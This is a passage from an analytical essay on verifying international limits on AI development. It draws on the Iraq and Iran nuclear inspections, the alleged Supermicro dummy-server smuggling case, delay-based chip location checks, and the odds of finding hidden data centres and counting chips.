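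The explanations suggest different remedies. An operator that is bluffing needs a way to reassure the verifier without reassuring its rival, which is hard when the rival is also the verifier. One that fears punishment for old violations needs assurance that admitting them will leave it better off. An AI company or government might have either motive. A reputation for secret progress, for example, could deter rivals or attract investors.

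### The aluminium tubes

American analysts were also suspicious because they had underestimated Iraq before. In November 1990 they judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, but after the war they learned that it had been much closer to having one. The Robb-Silberman Commission's official inquiry into the intelligence failure, *Case Study: Iraq* (2005), found that this humbling discovery influenced assessments for years.

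In 2001 US intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy thousands of tubes of high-strength aluminium. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear expertise, thought they were for 81-millimetre artillery rockets. The tubes had the same dimensions and alloy as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. They could have worked in a centrifuge, but badly. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges made with these tubes to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year.

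The CIA could easily have tested its view that the tubes were for centrifuges. Iraq had copied its rocket from an Italian one, and in September 2002 an officer suggested obtaining the Italian specifications. The agency declined because it had already decided what the tubes were for, and it called Iraq's explanation a "cover story". The Commission concluded that analysts had built a theory that "almost could not be disproved", because they took both supporting and contradictory facts as evidence for it.

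After the invasion, the Survey Group found that the tubes were most probably for rockets. One of the CIA's stronger arguments that they were for a secret weapons programme had been that Iraq demanded much greater precision than a rocket needed. Iraqi engineers had apparently tightened the specifications partly because they hoped to make the rockets more accurate and partly because they feared their superiors.

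Iraq's attempts to comply could also look like obstruction. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell cited an intercepted order to "remove" references to nerve agents as proof that Iraq was obstructing inspections. A later Pentagon study of Iraqi records, described in Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*, found that the order was instead part of Iraq's efforts to cooperate. According to the National Security Archive (2012), the CIA's own 2006 review faulted analysts for not looking at Iraq's behaviour "through an Iraqi prism".

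### When a signal carries no information

Bayes' rule shows what went wrong. It gives the odds that a suspicion is true after a new piece of evidence:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the suspicion is true ÷ chance of it if the suspicion is false)

Suppose an analyst starts out 70 per cent sure that the tubes are for centrifuges. The other percentages below are also invented.

| Evidence | Chance if for centrifuges | Chance if for rockets | Analyst's new belief in centrifuges |
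|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq says the tubes are for rockets | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| The tubes match a declared rocket | 10% | 90% | 21% |
| The same match, if the analyst assumes a deceiver would copy the rocket | 90% | 90% | 70% |

Honest and dishonest states would both say that the tubes were for rockets, so Iraq's statement should not change an analyst's estimate. Someone who started at 20 per cent would also stay there, and the denial could not settle the disagreement between the two analysts. The match with the rocket is informative unless the analyst assumes that any deceiver would have arranged it. An analyst who assumes this discards good evidence and has only prior belief to rely on.

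The same logic applies to Iraq's missing records. A state that destroyed its weapons secretly is as unable to prove it as a state that is still hiding them. Past deception is a good reason to start with high suspicion, but it is a mistake to use it again to explain away each new fact. Some analysts went further and treated Iraq's denials as evidence that it had weapons. That reasoning is wrong if they would also have counted a confession as evidence, because they should then have been more suspicious before Iraq said anything.

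Searches that find nothing ought to lower suspicion. If each inspection had an independent 50 per cent chance of finding a real programme, four that found nothing would reduce a 70 per cent suspicion to about 13 per cent. An analyst who assumes that Iraq can hide anything from inspectors would stay at 70 per cent, and further inspections would be pointless. Before each inspection, a verifier should therefore estimate how likely it is to find a violation if there is one, and write the figure down.

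Evidence is more useful when it is hard to fake. In 2002 an Iraqi buying agent tried to order autopilots for drones along with mapping software that covered the United States. American agencies took this as a sign that Iraq might attack the country. The agent said he had ordered the software by accident, as part of a package. A CIA analyst at first thought he was lying, because the seller's website did not offer the software on the same page as the autopilots. The analyst later found that the version of the site the agent had used in 2001 did offer them together. The check could have contradicted the agent, so the result supported his account. Doubts about the agencies' interpretation reached the head of the CIA too late to soften their joint estimate.

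The agencies did better on missiles, correctly judging that Iraq had exceeded the UN's 150-kilometre range limit. The Commission suggests that this was because sensors outside the country could measure some of the relevant facts. No outside sensor can measure what a government intends to do with a drone or a tube. Limits on AI will likewise be easier to check if they refer to quantities such as compute rather than to an operator's purpose.

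### Access to undeclared places

The IAEA's main lesson from 1991 was that a state could account accurately for its declared material while running a secret programme at the same site. The agency already had the authority to demand special inspections elsewhere, but had never used it. In 1997 it adopted a model Additional Protocol, a supplement that states can add to their existing agreements. A state that accepts it must declare more, including where it makes centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit many more places and take environmental samples there, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for a building on a site they are already inspecting.

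The protocol lets a state protect secrets during a visit, for example by covering equipment, provided that inspectors can still do their work. Inspectors therefore have to negotiate access even when their right to it is clear. In August 2003 Iran said it was open to unannounced visits but wanted guarantees that inspectors would respect its military secrets, according to RFE/RL (2003). The protocol also binds only states that accept it. Iran signed it in December 2003 and stopped applying it in 2006.

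Inspectors use environmental sampling to find traces of past activity at a site. They wipe surfaces with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory searches the cloth for uranium particles and measures the isotopes in each. Enrichment plants handle uranium as a gas, and small leaks settle as dust. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, so a particle with much more has been enriched.

### Kalaye Electric

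According to Iran Watch's *Kalaye Electric*, Iran at first described Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran, as a watch factory that also made a few centrifuge parts. Iran insisted that it had never used nuclear material there. Iran's agreement with the IAEA did not require it to declare a workshop that only made parts, as the IAEA (2003) acknowledged in June, so the agency had to ask Iran to grant access voluntarily.

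During an IAEA visit in March 2003, Iranian officials refused to open one of the buildings, saying they had no keys. By the time they allowed sampling in August, they had renovated the premises considerably, saying they were turning a storage building into a laboratory. The IAEA warned in its August 2003 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, that the changes might affect the accuracy of the sampling.

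The samples still contained particles of low and highly enriched uranium that did not match anything Iran had declared. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges at Kalaye with uranium gas. According to the IAEA's November 2003 report, the admission also explained why 1.9 kilograms of gas were missing. Iran had blamed leaking valves, but it had used the gas in the tests.

Iraq had falsified other accounts in the same way. It used uranium in undeclared experiments, some of which produced a small amount of plutonium, and years later reported that uranium as lost during processing. Every chemical process loses some material, so reported losses can hide a diversion. Failed and abandoned computing jobs could similarly hide undeclared work, so a verifier should check a sample of them as well as the successful ones.

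The particles did not show who had enriched the uranium. Iran said that it had never enriched uranium beyond 1.2 per cent and that the highly enriched particles had arrived on imported centrifuge parts. One diplomat quoted in Dawn's *Iran not cleared yet* thought their concentration at particular sites suggested that somebody had brought in material or equipment and removed it. The IAEA traced the parts to their foreign source and later found that most of the evidence supported Iran's explanation. In another case, it compared particles of depleted uranium with samples from the countries that had supplied Iran's shielded containers, and concluded that the particles could have come from the containers. Both investigations required other states to cooperate.

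### Which traces of AI work would last

The operator of a large AI project would find it hard to erase the traces that lie outside its control. Chip makers keep sales records, electricity companies keep bills, satellite operators keep old images, and former employees remember what they worked on. A substation built for a large data centre is as conspicuous as Tarmiya's power supply, and an operator that removed its chips before an inspection would still have to explain the building. These traces can show that a project had the means to train a large model, but they seldom show what it computed.

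Traces of the computation itself are much easier to remove. A chip's working memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, and an operator can overwrite its disks and logs. No known residue distinguishes a chip used last month for a forbidden training run from one used for permitted inference.

The trained model is the closest thing to such a residue, but the operator can encrypt its weights or move them abroad. If the verifier can test the model, it may find abilities or knowledge of recent events that contradict the declared training date. Even this is weak evidence, because the operator could have added the recent knowledge in a short, legal update.

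For this reason, a verifier of AI limits has to secure lasting evidence while the work is under way, by collecting commitments to logs and keeping copies of sensor data outside the operator's control. Inspectors should also watch when an operator deletes a forbidden model or retires a cluster of chips, because neither side will be able to reconstruct the event later. For a model, they would also need separate evidence that no other copy survives.

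## Dummy servers and the AI chip export controls

The United States already tries to verify where AI chips are. Since 2022 it has required a licence to send the most advanced ones to China, whether from the United States or from another country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the rule, can send officials to a foreign buyer for an end-use check, to confirm that the goods are at the location listed in the paperwork. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as extremely constrained. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told AI Frontiers, in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, that the bureau had "no reliable way" to know where chips go after the first export.

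Checking where a chip is located is much simpler than checking what it computes, so a limit on AI development would be harder to verify than this rule. Prosecutors in a New York criminal case allege in detail that an operator used decoys even against the location check.

### The alleged scheme

In March 2026 prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's AI chips. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice president; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* sets out the allegations.

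Liaw and Chang allegedly directed executives of an unnamed Southeast Asian company to order servers in its own name. Supermicro assembled many of them in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to the company. A logistics firm then repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and shipped them to customers in China, while false documents listed the Southeast Asian company as the end user. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth reached China between late April and mid-May 2025, but they do not give a total.

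In another case, reported by AI Frontiers, smugglers sent 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million to Russia, or about $37,500 a chip. At that price, the $510 million in shipments from those few weeks would buy roughly 13,600 chips. If they perform like Nvidia's H100, they could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold in the draft treaty described earlier in a little over two days. Supermicro audited the buyer in August, about three months after the shipments. Even if the auditors had recognised every replica, they would have been far too late to meet Nitze's standard of detection in time to respond.

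### What the courts have and have not established

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). A judge will sentence him in September 2027. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and that Chang has not appeared in court. Supermicro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

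On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a fourth man to the case, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese executive. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) accuses him of conspiring with Liaw and Chang to divert servers, partly on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that Shao and Chang are fugitives and that Liaw is awaiting trial. Megaspeed has said that its business is lawful and that it is conducting an internal inquiry.

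The new charges describe a second kind of decoy, a substitute customer. According to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), Supermicro's compliance staff put Megaspeed on hold in February 2025. Prosecutors allege that Liaw then asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers, and texted that the real buyer was Megaspeed. If so, the staff had been right to suspect Megaspeed, but the order returned under another company's name. A list of banned buyers cannot prevent such orders unless the verifier also tracks the servers after the sale.

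### What the inspectors could see

Prosecutors allege that the conspirators filled warehouses with thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas of the real ones. Supermicro's compliance team audited the stock in August 2025. Some of the same replicas were later placed in a warehouse that the Southeast Asian company had rented, ready for a Commerce Department inspection.

The alleged preparations suggest that the conspirators expected inspectors to count the boxes, read the labels and compare the serial numbers with the sales records. Before the Commerce visit, Sun and another broker unpacked replicas and used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial number stickers, which they moved onto other boxes and onto the replicas. They then repacked the replicas in Supermicro boxes. An inspector who made those checks would have found everything in order, because the serial numbers were real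 even though the stickers were on replicas.

| Check | What a replica needs to pass it | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Count the boxes | A box | Anything about the contents |
| Read labels and serial numbers | A sticker from a real machine | Whether the sticker belongs to this machine |
| Look at the machine | The right case, ports and weight | Whether the chips inside are real |
| Switch it on | A computer that starts up | A cheaper chip in place of the declared one |
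| Put a cryptographic challenge to the chip | A genuine chip, or a connection to one | What the chip has computed |

A replica becomes more expensive with each check in the table. To pass the last one, the box must contain the controlled chip itself, much as a fake warhead filled with real uranium would still use up its owner's uranium. The alleged replicas had to pass only the first two or three checks. In Field Test 34, inspectors who could only weigh and measure weapons from outside recognised 3 per cent of the fakes.

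Storage also made the deception easier. An operator faking a working data centre would have to fake its cooling equipment, network cables and electricity bill. Boxed servers in a warehouse need none of these, so the replicas did not have to function. An inspector could still have doubted the buyer's story without special equipment, since a company seldom spends hundreds of millions of dollars on computers that age quickly and then keeps them in boxes. An agreement could require operators to install declared chips by a deadline or explain the delay.

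The audit was also weak because, if the allegations are true, one of the people directing the deception sat on the board of the company that carried out the audit. *Supermicro's co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the buyer had also become one of Supermicro's 15 largest customers. An earlier inquiry had found nothing either. After Ernst & Young resigned in the middle of its 2024 audit, Supermicro's board had a new director review 11 export transactions that the accountants had noted, and she saw no evidence that anyone had tried to evade the rules. Those transactions were chosen because of particular concerns, not at random, so the clean result is little evidence about the other shipments.

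### Switching on a random sample

The easiest way to improve the inspections would have been to plug in some of the machines. If half the machines in a large warehouse are fake and an inspector plugs in five at random, the chance that all five are real is (½)⁵, or about 3 per cent, so the inspector has a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one fake. The sampling formula used earlier for sites gives almost the same answer for a warehouse of 1,000 machines.

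| Share of machines that are fake | Chance that five tests find one | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 1 |
| Half | 97% | 5 |
| One in ten | 41% | 29 |
| One in a hundred | 5% | 299 |

The number of tests needed to detect fakes depends on the share of machines that are fake and hardly at all on the size of the warehouse, so five tests work about as well for 10,000 machines as for 1,000. Five tests are a good defence against wholesale replacement, which is what prosecutors allege, but a poor one against an operator that removes one machine in a hundred. Removing so few may not matter, because at a site with 10,000 chips it would yield 100, which would need most of a year to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

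These figures hold only if the inspector chooses the machines. If the operator's staff fetch them, or have a day to prepare, the sample may contain only real ones. The inspector should pick serial numbers at random on arrival and watch each machine as it is taken from the shelf and plugged in. A large AI server can draw around 10 kilowatts at full load, more than many warehouses can easily supply at one point, so the inspector may have to bring equipment or take the sample elsewhere under seal. Either would cost little compared with a server priced at about $300,000.

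### A challenge that only a genuine chip can answer

A computer that starts up may still contain the wrong chip, and its software can display a false serial number. A cryptographic challenge deals with both problems. The manufacturer builds a secret number, called a private key, into each chip and keeps a matching public key on file. The inspector sends the chip an unpredictable random number, the chip signs it with its private key, and the inspector checks the signature with the public key. A replica can't produce a valid signature because it has no private key, and a recording of an earlier reply fails because the random number is new each time. Nvidia's data-centre chips have had built-in keys of this kind since the H100.

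The key gives a chip an identity that, unlike a label, nobody can move to another server with a hair dryer. It also makes the manufacturer's sales records more useful. These records list the chips in each server, so an inspector can check for those specific chips, and the operator can't use one real server to pass inspection for ten boxes.

A correct reply proves that the genuine chip answered, but the chip may be somewhere else. A box with a hidden network connection could pass the question to a real machine in another country. Inspectors can prevent this by disconnecting the machine from outside networks and testing it in a shielded space, or by timing the reply. An operator with a good laboratory might also extract a key from a chip, because manufacturers designed most of these protections against ordinary thieves and hackers. Each key would impersonate only one chip, so the operator would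 have to repeat the extraction for every chip it wanted to hide.

### Records and cameras

Manufacturers also have service records, which can help show whether servers are in use in a way that a sticker cannot. Customers who run thousands of servers download software updates, report faults and order spare parts. A company that buys $2.5 billion of equipment and never asks for a repair is probably not using it. A lack of requests is weak evidence about one machine, which might just be reliable, but much stronger evidence about several thousand. These records also build up between visits without any work by the inspector.

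Surveillance cameras recorded the alleged preparation of the replicas, and the Justice Department published images from the footage. Cameras can therefore record what an inspection would miss, but the verifier must receive the images before the inspection is over. The IAEA has long used cameras and seals to watch nuclear material between visits. In a chip warehouse, the verifier would need to own the cameras, or at least receive signed copies of the images as they are taken. The cameras should cover the doors in particular, because an operator needs to move real servers out and replicas in, and a box leaving at night is easier to interpret than one on a shelf.

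American officials have also secretly placed tracking devices in shipments they considered at high risk of diversion, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). The main advantage of this method is that it does not require the buyer's cooperation, but a device in the packaging no longer tracks the servers once they are repackaged. In the alleged scheme, a shipping company put the servers into new boxes before they went to China.

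### Measuring distance by delay

All of these checks require somebody to visit a site or at least watch it. Location verification would let chips report from wherever they are, using a timed version of the cryptographic challenge described above. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number over the internet and measures how long the signed reply takes to come back.

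A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. In a round trip of t milliseconds, it can therefore reach a chip at most

100 × t kilometres

away and come back. If a landmark in Singapore receives a reply after 5 milliseconds, the chip is within about 500 kilometres. Even at the speed of light in empty space, which no signal can exceed, the limit would be 750 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds by fibre.

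The operator can delay a reply but cannot make it faster than the laws of physics allow, so a chip may appear farther away than it is, but never closer. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, considers this approach harder to falsify than satellite positioning, though much less precise. Its *Location Verification for AI Chips* also concludes that chip makers could add it cheaply through software alone, and that it would work best with a central register of chips.

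A fast reply is strong evidence that a chip is near the landmark, but a slow one is only weak evidence that it is far away. If the Singapore landmark measures 30 milliseconds, the chip could be in Shenzhen, or it could be in Singapore behind a congested network. Congestion varies from minute to minute, so the landmark can repeat the test hundreds of times and keep the fastest reply. Delays inside the chip are harder to remove, and each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the radius of the circle where the chip could be. Even short delays matter near a border. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from China, so a landmark there would need a reply within about 1.4 milliseconds to rule out a chip on the other side.

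### What a missing reply means

A chip that is switched off does not reply. Silence is the hardest result to interpret because the chip may be in a smuggler's crate, in a warehouse awaiting installation, or broken. In the alleged scheme, the stored servers' silence would have had an ordinary explanation, at least for some weeks. A rule could limit how long a chip may stay silent before an inspector visits and switches it on.

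False alarms would be common. If a million exported chips each had to respond once a week, and one in a thousand failed to do so for an innocent reason (both figures are invented), the bureau would receive 1,000 false alarms a week, more than it could investigate. But innocent failures would mostly be scattered across many owners, whereas the chips in a diverted shipment would stop responding at about the same time. Hundreds of chips from the same order that stop responding within two weeks of each other therefore deserve a visit long before any single unresponsive chip does.

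*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compares several ways of locating chips by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they are. It favours delay measurements, with physical inspections to follow up leads, over video calls, mailed-in hardware and inventory software. It also warns that the delay method has "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. CSET expects the method to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, rather than prove where every chip is. It recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after the chip changes hands, and having a certified third party run the landmarks so that chip companies do not police their own customers.

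Verifiers also learn little from a chip's location about who benefits from it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might serve an American company's regional customers or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The landmark would measure the same delay in both cases.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

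Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location verification for exported AI chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed it in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could implement the measures, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He had nothing from them in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

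In December 2025 Nvidia described an optional service that lets data-centre owners monitor their chips, and Reuters reported that the software could estimate a chip's location from communication delays. An honest owner could use it to find a stolen server, but a smuggler would not install it. It becomes a verification tool only if chips are required to respond to location checks and someone acts when they do not.

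The bill as a House committee passed it in March 2026 would not necessarily bring that about. It lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including site audits, company statements and delay-based pings. Company statements would not have stopped the alleged scheme, which already relied on false documents about the end user. The audits need only be "periodic". In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who says she has no legal experience, objects to this, arguing that inspections must be random or at very short notice. The alleged events support her, since the brokers are accused of staging the replicas before the Commerce visit.

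The committee's text is better on tampering. It would require companies to report any attempt to disable or deceive a mechanism, and any case where the mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden destinations. Ordinary network faults could also cause such failures, so the bill allows time to check and repair the mechanism before reporting. Basic mechanisms would become compulsory within a year of enactment, and stronger ones could take about four years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, co-written by Avellar and published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes simpler checks that the institute thinks the government could introduce in roughly one year.

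Congress may settle part of this in its annual defence bill. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the text released on 8 December 2026 includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote on it that week. The bill would also require a licence for remote access to AI chips, which would partly close the gap in the Singapore example.

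The committee's version of the Chip Security Act also lets the Commerce Department keep a register of the location and user of every advanced chip exported from the United States. Rehman wants the register to be compulsory because its records could later help verify a treaty. But they would cover only American exports, so a verifier would still have to account for chips that never left the United States and chips that China makes itself.

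## Undeclared data centres in a hypothetical US–China agreement

Suppose that the United States and China agree to ban training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. Each country declares its AI chips and data centres, and may make up to 40 challenge visits a year to undeclared sites in the other. China declares nearly all its chips but hides a cluster of 10,000. A register of exported chips would not reveal the cluster if its chips were made in China or had already been smuggled in.

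The United States could just as easily be the party that cheats. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a list of findings from a research group that tracks AI development, puts the American share of AI compute since 2022 at 72 per cent and the Chinese share at about 10 per cent. If each country hid the same fraction of its compute, the United States would hide about seven times as much. Most published estimates concern China, so the figures below do too.

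### The size of the hidden cluster

At 40 per cent of top speed, 10,000 chips like the H100 perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so they reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates the power that chips need by multiplying their number by each chip's share of its server's power, then adding 14 per cent for other computing equipment. An eight-chip server draws about 10 kilowatts, so 10,000 chips and that other equipment need roughly 14 megawatts. Cooling and electrical losses could raise the site's total to 20 megawatts.

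| Hidden chips | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Power for computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 289 days | 29 days | 1.4 MW |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 2.9 days | 14 MW |
| 100,000 | 2.9 days | 7 hours | 143 MW |

If the agreement set a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the cluster would exceed it in less than three days. An operator willing to wait a month would need only 1,000 chips and a tenth of the power.

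Chinese chips would make the site somewhat easier to find because they would use more power. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has computing power equal to about 81,000 H100s and uses 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. At that efficiency, the hidden cluster would need 21 megawatts for its computing equipment instead of 14.

### What satellites and public records reveal

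Epoch AI usually learns of a data centre from news, company announcements or social media, and then looks for it in satellite images. Cooling units with large fans, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. They confirmed the site by comparing its buildings with an Amazon data centre in Indiana.

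Analysts can estimate a data centre's power by counting its cooling fans. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI once calculated an implausible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

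Outsiders can see far more of the world's AI computing capacity than they could until recently. The dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025. Epoch AI estimates that its data-centre database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent.

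Most of the owners were not hiding their sites, and many had announced them, so the 46 per cent is not the chance of finding a hidden site. Epoch AI also leaves out most older sites and gives priority to large ones, so an intelligence agency might find more than it covers. Coverage of China is much thinner. According to Globaia's *The Build-out*, three of the 86 sites in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* in September 2026 were Chinese. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat the available figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds.

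The hidden cluster also needs only 20 megawatts, and Epoch AI warns that it may miss many sites below 100 megawatts. Some larger buildings are hard to recognise too. Amazon's standard design, for example, can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious cooling fans outside.

Heat and electricity use can also reveal an undeclared data centre. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, consider infrared images particularly promising because chips give off heat that is difficult to mask. They also suggest comparing electricity use with declared activity, as economists have done to question China's reported growth. But an operator might build underground, release the heat into a large body of water, or put the cluster inside a power plant, where heat and heavy electrical equipment are normal. A government that controls the electricity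 company could also falsify the company's records.

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and inspections of suspicious sites as supplements to their six main verification layers because a determined state could evade these checks. But concealment can create other risks of exposure. Only a few companies have built data centres underwater, for example, so a state that hired one would give intelligence agencies a small, obvious group of people to approach.

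The cluster might be hardest to spot inside a declared data centre. Another 14 megawatts at a site the size of Horinger would raise its power use by 8 per cent, well within the error of an estimate made from cooling fans. The IAEA deals with a similar problem by checking a nuclear plant's design for hidden rooms and pipes, including during construction. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centres.

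### Ordinary buildings as decoys

Suppose satellite images and power records leave the verifier with 200 buildings (an invented number) of about the right size whose use it cannot confirm, and one contains the cluster. Forty random visits a year would give the verifier a 20 per cent chance of finding it. During a single 29-day run, the verifier could make only about three visits, and its chance would be 1.5 per cent.

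An operator could lower these odds by putting cooling units, generators and a substation beside empty buildings. With 100 such decoys, the yearly chance falls to 13 per cent. Expensive decoys are a poor investment when the verifier can cancel their effect by paying for more visits. A verifier limited to 40 visits can't do this, so a treaty with a fixed quota makes expensive decoys more attractive.

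The verifier can make decoys more expensive by checking buildings for heat. Epoch AI's cost model implies that the building, land and power equipment for a 14-megawatt site would cost about $170 million, and the computers another $370 million. A decoy that only has to look right from above could cost much less than $170 million. But an empty building gives off no heat, so to fool an infrared camera the operator would have to use 14 megawatts continuously, which costs about $10 million a year at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. A year of electricity for 100 such decoys would cost more than the real cluster. The verifier should therefore use infrared images to rule out empty buildings before using any of its visits.

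Ordinary buildings that use a lot of electricity hide an undeclared data centre better than decoys do, and they cost the operator nothing. A conventional data centre that hosts websites has the same generators and cooling units as an AI data centre, and a refrigerated warehouse has some of them. The verifier could ask owners for evidence of normal business, such as customers and deliveries, and visit only the buildings whose owners cannot supply any.

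Public plans can also act as decoys, even if nobody intended them to. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* draws on a Bloomberg investigation to describe projects that local authorities, mostly in Xinjiang and Qinghai, had approved. Outsiders could learn from the approvals where to look, but a permit does not prove that the developer obtained the chips. A verifier with 40 visits that treated every permit as a possible hidden cluster would use 39 of them on these projects.

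Analysts can also mislead themselves without a decoy. *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, an unsigned essay, speculates that a huge military complex could hide an effort to build AI with human-level general abilities. It acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but adds that China would try to conceal any. American analysts reasoned the same way about Iraq's aluminium tubes. If analysts do not count missing cooling equipment and power lines as evidence against the theory, no site visit could provide such evidence.

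### Counting chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend concentrating on chips and their supply chain instead of hoping to detect secret data centres. Only a few factories make the chips, and a chip is more closely tied to AI work than a building is. Verifiers can use an accounting method similar to the one inspectors used for Iraq's missiles:

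hidden chips ≤ (chips made at home + chips imported) − (chips verified + chips exported or destroyed)

The verifier can use this calculation to work out how much could be hidden, however well the operator has disguised the building. But any error in the totals carries over to the result.

Smuggling causes the largest error. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000, which the report equates to about a quarter of what China made or imported legally. The legal and domestic total must therefore be about 1.2 million. If inspectors had verified 1.8 million (an invented figure), and China had exported and destroyed none, the calculation would give:

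| Assumed smuggling | Total chips | Chips left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 1.49 million | −310,000 |
| 660,000 | 1.86 million | 60,000 |
| 1.6 million | 2.8 million | 1 million |

The negative result would show only that the smuggling estimate was too low. Under the highest estimate, there could be 100 hidden clusters of 10,000 chips each. To rule out even one such cluster, the verifier would have to know the total number of chips to within about half a per cent.

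Other estimates suggest that such precision is a long way off. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 advertisements for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. It called the data patchy and probably unreliable. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That total includes chips that Chinese users rent remotely, which a search of Chinese territory would not find. The agreement would therefore also need to cover cloud companies in other countries.

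#### Trade records

Governments on both sides of a border record the same trade, so a verifier can compare their figures. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the whole difference consisted of eight-chip servers at $300,000 each, it would represent about 85,000 chips. Hiding this trade completely would have required falsifying the records in both countries. Once an agreement was in force, however, China would have a reason to falsify its own records, so the verifier should collect existing customs data before negotiations give anyone a motive to change it.

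#### Domestic production

China could also make undeclared chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Even if it smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI. A verifier can therefore count memory as well as finished chips, and an operator with a secret production line would have to falsify both counts. Even so, a small share of Nvidia's output is a lot of compute. Horinger, which runs on Huawei's chips, has eight times the computing power of the hidden cluster.

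#### Errors in production totals

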